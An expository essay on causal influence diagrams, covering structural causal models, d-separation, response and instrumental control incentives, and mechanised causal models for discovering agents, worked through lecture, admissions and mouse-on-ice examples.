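# Object-level and mechanism variables in causal influence diagrams of agents

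## Causal models, influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what an agent observes, what it decides, what the decision affects and what the agent is trying to achieve, and its arrows show which of these depend on which. Researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of its surroundings an agent has reason to react to and which it has reason to change. The agent can be a person, a company, an animal or a piece of software. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that the analysis assumes only that the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals, and requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside. They claim only that it gives imperfect predictions.

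An ordinary diagram of this kind covers a single run of the situation, in which the agent sees something, acts, and gets a result. Its nodes are object-level variables, which each take a value in that run. The agent's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, has no node of its own. Some questions about agents depend on how the policy would change if the world worked differently. To answer them, researchers add a second layer of nodes called mechanism variables, which fix how each object-level variable depends on its causes. One layer is still enough for many questions, and the case for adding a second depends on which questions those are.

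Causal influence diagrams draw on several fields. Ronald Howard introduced the value of information in 1966, and decision analysts were drawing influence diagrams by the 1980s. In the 1990s David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed combining these diagrams with the theory of causation. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch later extended influence diagrams to games with several players. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats their work as the first synthesis of game theory with Judea Pearl's account of causation. That may be slightly generous, because Hammond, Fox and colleagues point out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) that the arrows between non-decision variables in Koller and Milch's diagrams need not be causal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the causal version of the diagrams to formalise the problem of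 getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Structural causal models

Every causal influence diagram is built on a structural causal model, an idea of Pearl's. The model has a set of variables, each with one equation and one random input. The equation computes the variable from some of the other variables and from the random input, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Once the random inputs have values, the equations determine the values of all the variables. Formally, the model is a tuple ⟨E, V, F, P⟩, where E is the set of random inputs, V the set of variables, F the set of equations and P the probability distribution of the inputs. Both Carey and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues assume that the random inputs are independent of one another.

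The running example in the paper by Carey and colleagues is a lecture that may or may not go online. Let L be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, let A be the percentage of students who attend, and let T be their average test score. The paper gives no numbers, so take these for illustration:

$$A = 80 - 30L + E_A$$

$$T = 40 + 0.3A + 5L + E_T$$

Both random inputs average zero. Going online lowers attendance by thirty points, and attendance improves test marks, but students can also revise from the recording, which adds five marks. Assume for now that the faculty office sets L by tossing a coin, so L has an equation too.

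The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left, which gives L → A, L → T and A → T. The arrows must not form a loop.

An intervention changes one equation and leaves the others alone. A hard intervention, written do(A = 100), replaces the equation for A with a constant. The graph loses every arrow into A, and the average test score becomes 70 + 5L. This differs from observing full attendance, which is evidence that the lecture was not online, because setting attendance to 100 provides no evidence about L. A soft intervention replaces the equation with another, which may take different inputs. If the department starts keeping a register, for example, attendance might follow A = 90 − 10L + E_A. Hard interventions are the special case in which the new equation ignores its inputs.

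The notation $T_l$ means the value that T would take under do(L = l). With the random inputs at zero, the score is 64 without the online version and 60 with it. To isolate the effect through attendance, $T_{A_l}$ denotes the score that would result if L kept its actual value but attendance behaved as though L were l. If the lecture is not in fact online, $T_{A_1}$ is 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 55, because attendance falls as if the lecture were online but students get no recording. Going online therefore lowers the score by four marks in total, and by nine through attendance alone.

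The same model can be used to work out what would have happened in a particular case. If the lecture was not online one year, attendance was 70 and the score was 63, the equations imply that $E_A$ = −10 and $E_T$ = 2. Setting L to 1 and recomputing with the same inputs shows that attendance would have been 40 and the score 59. Pearl calls these three steps abduction, action and prediction. Such counterfactuals are the top level of his causal hierarchy, followed by interventions and then correlations. Each level requires stronger assumptions than the one below, and the definition of a response incentive uses counterfactuals.

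### Reading independence off a graph

A graph also determines which variables can be statistically dependent, and d-separation is the test for this. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain X → W → Z or a fork X ← W → Z whose middle variable W is known, or a collider X → W ← Z where neither W nor anything downstream of W is known. If the known variables block every path between two variables, they d-separate the two variables, which are then independent given the known variables, whatever the equations are. If some path stays open, at least one choice of probabilities makes the two variables dependent given the known variables.

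Hammond and colleagues illustrate this on a graph with four variables, relabelled here, whose arrows are C → W, C → A, W → A and W → B. A and B can be related given C, because the fork A ← W → B stays open. They are independent given W, because knowing W closes both the fork and the longer route A ← C → W → B, where W is in the middle of a chain.

Observing a collider opens a route between its causes, so causes that were independent can become dependent. Suppose that in the lecture example illness also reduces attendance, so that the graph contains L → A ← illness and A is a collider. Illness is independent of the faculty's coin toss. But if we know that attendance was poor, learning that the lecture was online makes illness less likely, because the online format already helps explain the poor attendance.

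### From a causal model to a decision problem

To turn the lecture model into a decision problem, we remove the coin toss and let a lecturer who wants good test results choose L. We then rename L as the decision D and T as the utility U.

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles that has three kinds of node. Chance nodes describe the environment, decision nodes describe what the agent does, and utility nodes describe what it is trying to maximise. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a chance or utility node has its usual causal meaning. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it decides. The decision can depend on that variable but doesn't have to.

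The graph contains no numbers. Carey and colleagues add them in their structural causal influence model, which has an equation for every chance and utility node and a distribution for the random inputs. The decision has no equation until the agent chooses one. The later separation between a decision and the rule behind it starts from this missing equation.

The agent fills the gap with a decision rule, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. Carey and colleagues let the rule use a private random input as well, so that the agent can toss coins, while Hammond and colleagues write it directly as a conditional probability π(d | pa), where pa stands for the observed values of the decision's parents in the graph. An agent's decision rules taken together are its policy. With a single decision the two coincide, and all the results below concern that case. Once a policy π is in place the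 diagram becomes an ordinary causal model, written $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, with a joint distribution over all its variables:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) = \pi(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\prod_{V \neq D}\Pr(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)$$

The expected utility of π is the average, under this distribution, of the sum of the agent's utility nodes. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. In the lecture example, the lecturer observes nothing useful yet, so a policy is just a choice of 0 or 1. With the numbers above, the optimal policy keeps the lecture offline, which gives an expected 64 marks, compared with 60 if the lecture goes online.

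### What an agent has reason to respond to

Decision analysts already had two measures that look like incentives. A variable has positive value of information if the agent could get more utility by observing it before deciding, and positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by setting it at will. Both measure what the agent would gain from an ability it may not have, so Carey and colleagues object that they overstate the influences on its actual behaviour. For example, a chess program would always gain from setting its opponent's next move to "resign", and a pilot whose altimeter is broken beyond repair would still gain from reading the altitude, but these facts have little to do with how the program plays or how the pilot flies.

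So the question becomes what an agent with its actual senses will let its decision depend on. Tom Everitt and his co-authors, in *Agent Incentives* (2021), call the answer a response incentive. An agent has a response incentive to a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some value x and some setting ε of the random inputs for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon) \quad \text{in } \mathcal{M}_{\pi^*}$$

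An agent has an incentive to respond to X if, under every optimal policy, changing X while holding all random factors fixed changes the decision in at least one case. If even one optimal policy does not depend on X, the agent can do as well as possible without responding to X, so it has no incentive to respond.

The graph admits a response incentive to X exactly when a directed path from X to the decision D remains after all useless information links are removed. A link from an observation W to D is useless if W is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations.

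There is always an optimal policy that uses only the useful observations, so if no path from X to the decision remains, changes to X cannot affect that policy's decision. Conversely, if a path remains, some equations compatible with the graph make every optimal policy respond to X. This is the sense in which the graph "admits" the incentive, and the actual equations may not produce it.

*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. Race influences which high school an applicant attends, the high school influences the applicant's education, and education influences the grade. Accuracy depends on the grade and the prediction. The model's two inputs are the applicant's high school and gender.

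Once the prediction and the high school are known, gender gives no further information about accuracy. Knowing the prediction blocks the chain gender → prediction → accuracy. It also opens the path gender → prediction ← high school → education → grade → accuracy, because the prediction is a collider there, but knowing the high school blocks that path. The link from gender to the prediction is therefore useless and is removed. The link from high school stays, because the path high school → education → grade → accuracy is open given the prediction and gender.

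(An earlier criterion by Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen also held the observation under test fixed along with the others. Taken literally, that version misses the high school, since nothing is informative once one already knows it.)

With gender's link gone, two variables have a directed path to the prediction. They are the high school and, through it, race. The model never sees race. It responds to race all the same, because changing an applicant's race would in some cases have changed the school and with it the prediction. Education and grade, which matter far more to the outcome, get no response, since nothing leads from them to the model. The criteria for the older measures give a different pattern on the same graph:

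| Variable | Value of information | Value of control | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | no | yes | yes |
| High school | yes | yes | yes |
| Gender | no | no | no |
| Education | yes | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | yes | no |

A "yes" means only that the incentive is possible given the graph. Race has no value of information because it adds nothing to what the model can already infer from the high school. It has value of control because a predictor that could change upstream causes could make grades easier to predict, though no admissions model has that ability.

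A decision is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if changing the attribute, with everything else about the case carried over, would not have changed the decision. Carey and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is no response incentive to it. The university can therefore have a predictor that is both as accurate as possible and fair with respect to gender, but it might not get one, because an optimal model could depend on gender without losing accuracy. With race, the graph allows cases where every maximally accurate model is unfair.

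A toy case from Carey and colleagues shows how the same incentive can come from bad records. An insurer's model predicts car accidents from home address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded without affecting how many happen. The model is scored against the records, so using the address improves its score and makes its predictions respond to race. Age does affect accidents in the example, but the predictions don't respond to it because the model has no access to it. The label "unfair" is open to dispute here. Some critics of counterfactual fairness don't object to an influence that passes through a legitimate predictor, as address might be, and Carey and colleagues leave for future work a version of the criterion that distinguishes between paths.

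### What an agent has reason to influence

The companion notion concerns variables that the agent can affect and whose value matters to it. Carey and colleagues call it a control incentive, and *Agent Incentives* has the name that stuck, instrumental control incentive. In the 2020 formulation, an agent has one on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is a situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that it may find itself in and an alternative decision d such that

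$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\right]$$

The left side uses the nested construction from the lecture model. The agent follows its optimal policy, but X takes the value it would have had under the other decision. If this changes utility, the decision affects utility partly through its influence on X.

With the illustrative numbers, the lecturer does best by staying offline, which yields 64 marks. If the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would be online, the score would drop to 55. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

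The definition requires a difference, which can be in either direction. Suppose that recordings were worth fifteen marks instead of five. Going online then yields 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 marks against 64, so the lecturer puts the lecture online even though this empties the hall. If attendance could stay at its offline level, the score would be 79. Attendance therefore still satisfies the definition, but nobody would say that the lecturer went online in order to influence attendance. Reading "control incentive" as "aim" is a mistake in cases like this. A 2015 proposal by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tries to capture intention by identifying which nodes determine the optimal policy. *Agent Incentives* describes their concept as more refined, but objects that they never properly formalised it and that it may not apply to every diagram.

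Under the graphical criterion, a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from D to U through X. If no directed path runs from D to X, then X takes the same value under every decision. If none runs from X to U, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

For the converse, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which every variable on the path copies the one before it and every variable off the path is zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have under decision 0, utility would be 0.

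Their full lecture diagram has more in it than attendance. Illness and the number of graduate students in the class both affect how many people turn up, and the lecturer also happens to know the reviews of a recent paper of theirs. The criterion finds instrumental control incentives on attendance and on test performance, which lie downstream of the decision. It finds none on illness or on the number of graduate students, which matter to the result but which the lecturer cannot influence. The paper reviews fail on both counts. (One sentence in the paper has the lecturer benefiting from magical control over any node in the diagram, reviews included. The figure's caption denies it, and the caption is right, since the reviews could affect the test only by swaying a lecturer who is already choosing as well as possible.)

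Response incentives apply to different variables in the same diagram. The lecturer has a response incentive to the number of graduate students, which can be known in advance and is useful for the decision. There is no response incentive to illness, which would be useful to know about but can't be known at the time, or to the reviews, which are known but not useful. No chance variable in the diagram has both kinds of incentive, and none could with a single decision, because a response incentive requires a path from the variable to the decision, the other kind requires a path from the decision to the variable, and the graph has no loops.

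### Why the diagram must show the full causal structure

The incentives read from a diagram depend on its arrows being correct, and observational data is not always enough to distinguish a correct graph from an incorrect one. The appendix of *Agent Incentives* gives two pairs of diagrams as examples. Within each pair, the diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy but imply different incentives.

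In two influence diagrams, an agent chooses D from 0 and 1, and X copies D. The first diagram has arrows into U from both X and D, with U = X + D. The second has no arrow from X to U, and U = 2D. Since X always equals D, no record of the agent's behaviour and payoffs could distinguish the diagrams. To test for an instrumental control incentive on X, suppose the agent chooses 1, its best option, but X takes the value it would have had under 0. In the first diagram utility falls from 2 to 1, so the incentive is present. In the second, utility stays at 2, so it is absent. If X does affect U, the second diagram wrongly omits the incentive.

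According to the paper, X also has positive value of control in the first diagram. The graph allows this, but with the numbers given, direct control over X would add nothing if X can only be 0 or 1, because choosing D = 1 already sets X to 1.

The diagrams in the remaining pair differ in the direction of the arrow between X and Y. In the first, a coin sets Y, X copies Y, the agent sees X, and U = X + D. In the second, the coin sets X and Y copies X. The path Y → X → D in the first diagram shows that the agent may have a response incentive to Y. In the second, forcing Y to a new value changes nothing else. With this payoff, D = 1 is best whatever X is, so the agent would behave the same way in both diagrams, which is why the paper claims only that Y *can* have a response incentive. If the agent instead earns 1 for matching X and 0 otherwise, every optimal policy copies X, so forcing Y to flip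 changes the decision in the first diagram but not in the second.

Both members of each pair satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's older definition of a causal influence diagram. That definition requires, roughly, that everything the decision affects be downstream of it, and constrains the other arrows less strictly. It is adequate for computing the best decision but too weak for inferring incentives from the diagram.

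*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a similar account of arrows into a utility node. Under its causal reading, an arrow means that the variable directly influences the value. A variable that contributes nothing directly may be left out when the value nodes are constructed, even if it matters through its effects. On this reading, the missing arrow from X in the diagram with U = 2D is a factual claim that X does not directly influence the value, which is false if X matters in its own right. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a plain-language account by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, states more generally that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

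*Agent Incentives* concedes that having to know the full causal structure is a burden, as it is for all causal modelling. It argues that designers often know the relevant arrows because they choose what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. That seems right for the arrows next to the agent, but it is less reassuring for arrows out in the world, where it may be unclear whether, for example, address affects accidents or only accident records.

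Another limitation of relying on structure is that the graph does not show how strong an incentive is. The lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance whether a full hall is worth thirty marks or a thousandth of a mark. Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of incentives and that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive because it derives what an agent has an incentive to do from a given causal graph. That paper instead aims to build incentives into a running personal assistant and measure whether its behaviour changes.

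Every criterion so far uses only object-level variables. The paths run from X to D, or from D through X to U, and each node on them takes its value in a single run. The interventions are also at the object level, since the definitions fix an optimal policy before changing X. The definitions refer to "every optimal policy", but the graph has no node for a policy or for the equation that turns attendance and recordings into marks. Yet when the marks from recordings rose from five to fifteen, the lecturer's best choice changed from offline to online, while the arrows in the diagram stayed the same.

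## A mouse on ice: separating variables from their mechanisms

The lecturer moved the lecture online because the equation for test scores had changed to make recordings worth more marks. To show this, a graph needs a node for the equation, another for the lecturer's decision rule, and an arrow from the first to the second. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds graphs of this kind and introduces them with the example of a mouse looking for cheese.

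The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, and D is its choice. The ground is icy, so its final square, X, matches its choice with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level diagram is D → X → U, with no arrow into D, because the mouse observes nothing before it chooses.

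This diagram has no node for the location of the cheese. The location is part of how U depends on X, since a mouse on the right gets the cheese with probability q and a mouse on the left with probability 1 − q. To let the mouse smell the cheese before choosing, a modeller would have to add the location as a variable.

If the mouse goes right, it either stays on course and finds the cheese on the right or slips and finds it on the left. Its chance of getting the cheese is

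$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

Going left gives 0.30. In general, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here. So right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either equals one half, the choice makes no difference.

Suppose the ice changes so that p = 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the opposite way. If the mouse has time to learn this, it goes left, ends up on the right three times out of four, and gets the cheese with probability 0.70 as before. If the mouse doesn't know the ice has changed, it goes right out of habit and gets the cheese with probability 0.30. Both cases have the same object-level diagram and the same new value of p, but the mouse's decision rule adapts to the change only in the first.

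### The two layers

Kenton and colleagues represent that response in a mechanised structural causal model, which is an ordinary structural causal model whose variables come in pairs. Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism variable Ṽ among its parents, and Ṽ specifies how V depends on its object-level parents. In the mouse example, X̃ is the behaviour of the ice, described by p, and Ũ is the placing of the cheese, described by q. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, which is just a probability of going right because the mouse observes nothing.

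The graph has three kinds of edge:

| Kind of edge | What it connects | In the mouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level | One object-level variable to another | D → X, X → U |
| Functional | A mechanism to the variable it governs | D̃ → D, X̃ → X, Ũ → U |
| Mechanism | One mechanism to another | X̃ → D̃, Ũ → D̃ |

The mechanism edges run against the order of events. In a single run, the mouse chooses and then slips, but the edge goes from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's. This isn't backwards causation, because the mouse's rule reflects how the ice already behaved before the run began. Kenton and colleagues connect these edges with Scott Garrabrant's idea that agents are a way for the future to influence the past, through the agents' model of the future.

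The values of a mechanism variable are functions or probability distributions, but otherwise it is like any other variable. It has causes and effects, and the model assumes a clear procedure for measuring and setting it. Setting X̃ is fairly easy by salting or polishing the ice, but setting D̃ is harder because someone would have to train the mouse to keep a fixed habit however slippery the ice is.

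Mechanism arrows may form loops, although object-level arrows may not. If a second mouse competes for the same cheese, each mouse's best decision rule can depend on the other's, so arrows run both ways between the two rules. Equations with such loops can have no solution or several, just as a game can have several equilibria. Kenton and colleagues assume that there is exactly one solution under every intervention. Hammond and colleagues, whose mechanised games this model adapts, do not make this assumption. They allow several decision rules to be rational responses to the same circumstances and ask what holds in every equilibrium.

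### Interventions with and without adaptation

A mechanism intervention on X changes the ice, and the mouse can adapt to the change. An object-level intervention on X changes the mouse's position in one run and leaves every mechanism, including the decision rule, as it was. Hammond and colleagues call the corresponding interventions in games pre-policy and post-policy, because the game changes either before or after the agents choose their policies.

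Kenton and colleagues illustrate the distinction by imagining that somebody puts the mouse in the same box repeatedly. The mouse can revise its decision rule between runs, using only what happened in earlier ones. A mechanism intervention is a change that applies in every run, so the mouse can learn about it. An observer measures the decision rule by waiting until the mouse's behaviour has settled, then recording its choices over many runs (strictly, infinitely many). An object-level intervention affects a single run after that point, and the mouse cannot prepare for it because no earlier run gave any sign of it.

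The chances of getting the cheese under several changes are as follows. In each case the mouse's behaviour had settled under the original values.

| Change | Mouse chooses | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | right | 0.70 |
| p = 0.25 in every run | left | 0.70 |
| p = 0.25 in one run | right | 0.30 |
| p = 0.6 in every run | right | 0.58 |
| p = 0.25 and q = 0.1 in every run | right | 0.70 |
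| Someone puts the mouse on the right-hand square in one run | right | 0.90 |

The mouse does not always respond to a mechanism intervention. Making the ice somewhat more slippery, with p = 0.6, lowers its chances of getting the cheese, but going right is still its best choice. Reversing both the ice and the cheese also leaves its choice unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. An experimenter who tried only these changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse ignores the ice.

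The table also shows that an intervention's level is separate from whether it is hard or soft. Changing p for one run is a soft intervention, since X still depends on the mouse's choice. Putting the mouse on the right-hand square in one run is a hard intervention. Both are at the object level because the mouse's rule has no time to adapt. Putting the mouse on the right-hand square in every run would be a hard intervention at the mechanism level. The mouse could learn about it but would have no reason to change its rule, since both choices would lead to the same square.

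Kenton and colleagues mention in a footnote that an object-level intervention can also be described in the full graph as a change to X̃ whose effects pass along the arrow to X but are blocked along the arrow to D̃. On this description, the mouse that gets 0.30 faces the same ice as the mouse that gets 0.70, but its arrow from X̃ to D̃ is blocked.

### Valued for its own sake or as a means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the placement of the cheese, so X̃ and Ũ both have arrows into D̃. But the mouse wants the cheese, and cares where it stands only because of the cheese. The arrows drawn so far don't show this difference. Kenton and colleagues detect it by cutting object-level links and checking which of the mouse's responses remain.

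They cut a link with a structural mechanism intervention. This sets the mechanism of a variable V to a value ṽ under which V no longer depends on its object-level parents:

$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}_V, \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v))$$

In the mouse's box, setting q to 0.5 does this for U. The mouse then gets the cheese half the time on either square, so X has no effect on U. Giving the mouse cheese in every run, wherever it stands, would also work.

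When X is cut off from U, the mouse's two choices give equal chances of cheese, whether the ice has p = 0.75 or p = 0.25. The mouse therefore has no reason to revise its rule when p changes from one to the other. It no longer responds to the change in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The arrow from Ũ to D̃ behaves differently. U has no effects to cut in this graph, so the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. A second check removes the effects of the decision by setting p to 0.5, so that the mouse is equally likely to end up on either square whatever it chooses. If the cheese then moves, the mouse has no reason to change its rule, because its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

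The definition combines both checks. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if

1. Ṽ can still respond to W̃ when structural mechanism interventions have removed the effects of W on its children, and
2. Ṽ never responds to W̃ when such interventions have removed the effects of V on its children.

The first condition identifies what the agent values for its own sake. If the mouse also liked the right-hand square for its warmth, it would still respond to the ice even if the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, so X̃ → D̃ would also be terminal. The definition allows X to be both an end and a means.

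The second condition excludes mechanisms that respond for some reason other than their effects. Suppose that salting the mouse's patch of ice sends brine onto a second patch in the box, where another animal slides about. The slipperiness of the second patch then responds to the slipperiness of the first, so there is an arrow between the two mechanisms. But the arrow fails the second condition, because the second patch would respond in the same way even if nothing depended on where the other animal ended up.

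The experimenter needs to make these cuts at the mechanism level. If the cheese stopped depending on the mouse's position in only one run, the mouse wouldn't know. Its rule would still reflect the old connection between position and cheese, so changing p in every run would still change the rule. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the mouse values its position for its own sake, rather than as a means to the cheese.

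### Finding the arrows by experiment

So far the graph has come from a description of the box. Kenton and colleagues also want to recover it from experiments on a system whose workings are unknown, starting from a list of variables that aren't labelled as decisions or utilities.

Kenton and colleagues test every ordered pair of variables, both object-level and mechanism, for an arrow. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, sets W to one value and then to another, and compares the distributions of V. If the distributions differ for at least one pair of values of W and one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from W to V. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery because the experimenter intervenes on everything except V. The method's correctness follows from the definition of an arrow in a structural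 causal model.

The mouse's box has six variables and therefore thirty ordered pairs. Here are some of the tests:

- **From D to X.** With the ice fixed at p = 0.75, make the mouse set off to the right and then to the left. Its position changes in distribution, so there is an arrow.
- **From D to U.** Hold the mouse's position fixed and change its choice. The chance of cheese stays the same, so there is no arrow. The choice matters only through the position.
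- **From X̃ to U.** Hold the position fixed and change the ice. Again the chance of cheese stays the same, so there is no arrow.
- **From X̃ to D̃.** Hold the cheese at q = 0.9 and change p from 0.75 to 0.25 in every run. The mouse's rule switches from right to left, so there is an arrow. With the cheese held at q = 0.5 the test would have found nothing, which is why the procedure has to go through different settings of the other variables.
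- **From D̃ to X̃.** Train the mouse to go left every time. The ice behaves as it did before, so there is no arrow.

Seven of the thirty tests find an edge, and the table above lists these edges. The procedure then sorts them into the three kinds. It stops with an error if an edge fits none of the kinds, such as one from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or if any object-level variable does not have exactly one mechanism parent. In either case, the chosen variables don't form a mechanised model. Otherwise, the experimenter runs the two cutting tests on each mechanism edge and marks the terminal ones.

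This requires many experiments, because a system with n object-level variables has 2n variables in total and 2n(2n − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair needs testing under many settings of the other variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that faster methods exist, though these usually need further assumptions. They expect their approach to suit software simulations best, where experiments are easy to run. They also assume that experimental data is available, and leave open when observation alone would be enough to discover an agent.

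### From terminal edges to agents

A second procedure turns the finished graph into a game graph. If a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ, the procedure labels V a decision and W a utility. It labels all other object-level variables chance variables. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent and get the same colour. The procedure then removes the mechanism variables and keeps the arrows between object-level variables.

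The only terminal edge in the mouse's graph is Ũ → D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable, as in the original description. In a chain of three physical variables whose mechanisms don't respond to one another, the procedure finds no terminal edges and returns a plain causal graph with no agent.

(Kenton and colleagues also give a reverse procedure, which restores the mechanism edges from a game graph using s-reachability, a graphical test of which mechanisms can matter to a decision. It can't restore arrows into the mechanisms of chance variables, because the game graph has no record of them.)

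The labelling rule relies on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They present this as the first formal causal definition of an agent. A firm qualifies because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The definition doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the system is trying to achieve.

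In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed defining an agent by how much an objective helps compress a description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. The mouse makes one choice between two options, so its policy is already as short as a description can be. Second, compression depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock could pass as an agent trying to stop the water. Testing for adaptation handles both cases, but it requires experiments, or at least a reliable judgement about how they would turn out.

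They also discuss Alex Flint's idea of an optimising system, a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. The mouse and its box might qualify together, but the definition doesn't determine which is the agent and which is the environment. Flint suggests looking for a part that someone could redirect towards another target. It isn't clear how to make this a test for decision nodes, since intervening on almost any node changes the outcome. The adaptation test does locate the agent in the graph, because it identifies which mechanism responds and then what that mechanism responds to.

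### The assumptions and the theorem

The labelling procedure will find a given decision under fairly weak conditions. The model must include the agent's utility or something on the path to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some mechanism interventions must also change the agent's best policy, and they must be carried out in a way that lets the agent respond. These conditions don't prevent false positives, where the procedure labels something as a decision when it isn't one. Kenton and colleagues make five stronger assumptions to guarantee a fully correct game graph.

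1. **Separate agents form separate pieces of the graph.** Draw an arrow from each decision to each of the same agent's utilities that it can reach without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Each connected piece of the resulting graph must belong to exactly one agent and contain at least one decision and one utility. This fails, for example, if two agents share a utility or if an agent's action has no path to its own utility.
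2. **Agents choose optimally after every set of mechanism interventions.** They maximise expected utility in every situation in which they may have to decide, including situations that their own policies would never lead to. With several agents, their policies form what game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium.
3. **Agents break ties consistently.** Each agent has a fixed order of preference among decision rules that are equally good in all situations, and always picks the first.
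4. **Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.** Nothing else in the system adapts for the sake of its effects.
5. **Interventions on a mechanism can produce any deterministic relationship between a variable and its parents.** A variable without parents can take any constant value.

The mouse example shows why the third assumption is needed. When X has no effect on U, both choices are equally good, so a mouse could switch sides for no reason each time the ice changed, and it would then seem to care about its position for its own sake. The fifth assumption requires more control over the ice than the single number p allows. The experimenter must be able to make the ice always carry the mouse where it chose to go, always the opposite way, always left, or always right.

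By the theorem, if a real system is a mechanised game satisfying all five assumptions, running the discovery procedure and then the labelling procedure returns its game graph exactly, including the arrows, the labels and the division of decisions and utilities among agents.

The proof uses a chain of copied values, like the one behind the criterion for instrumental control incentives. If a real decision D has a path to one of its agent's utilities, U, the fifth assumption lets the experimenter set up such a chain from D to U, so that an optimal agent chooses 1. The experimenter then inverts the equation for U so that the agent gets 1 only by choosing 0. The agent's decision rule changes, which reveals an arrow from Ũ to D̃, and the arrow remains when U has no effects. If the experimenter then cuts D off from its children, all decision rules become equally good, and consistent tie-breaking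 keeps the agent from changing its rule. The arrow is therefore terminal, and D and U get the right labels.

Conversely, suppose W is not a utility. If W's effects on its children are removed and all other mechanisms are held fixed, changing W̃ cannot affect any agent's expected utility, so no agent has a reason to respond and W is never labelled a utility. For variables that are not decisions, the proof uses the fourth assumption directly.

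That last step limits what the theorem can show. The procedure identifies decisions as things that adapt for the sake of their effects, and the fourth assumption says that only decisions do this. If the definition of an agent is right, the procedure finds agents. Someone who thinks a system could adapt in this way without being an agent will reject the fourth assumption, and the theorem is not an argument for it.

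The guarantee also requires the exact distribution under every intervention the procedure uses, which no finite series of trials can supply. The second assumption is hard for real animals to meet. A mouse that learns slowly or never notices a small change in the ice may fail to respond where an optimal mouse would, and the experimenter would then miss an arrow.

The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose someone who doesn't know about the cheese records only D and X. The mouse still adapts to changes in the ice, and X has no effects in this smaller model, so the procedure labels X a utility, as though the mouse wanted to be on the right for its own sake. Suppose instead that the modeller leaves out D and keeps X and U. The mechanism of X is now how often the mouse ends up on each square. If the cheese moves from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 and the mouse learns of it,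 the mouse ends up on the right 25 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent, so the procedure labels X a decision.

Kenton and colleagues give a similar example with the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision aimed at correct readings. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness instead. They don't regard these results as errors, since it is reasonable to say that somebody decided to produce that thermometer. They conclude that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to a choice of variables. They offer advice on making that choice, but no procedure.

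### The history of mechanism variables

Graphs had nodes for mechanisms well before anyone used them to represent adapting agents. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 conference paper whose online copy is dated 2013, Heckerman and Shachter consider a person deciding whether to smoke. They add a node c(s) that represents lung cancer as a function of smoking. Its four states are that smoking causes cancer, that smoking prevents it, that the person gets cancer whether or not they smoke, and that the person doesn't get it either way. Together, c(s) and the decision determine whether the person gets cancer.

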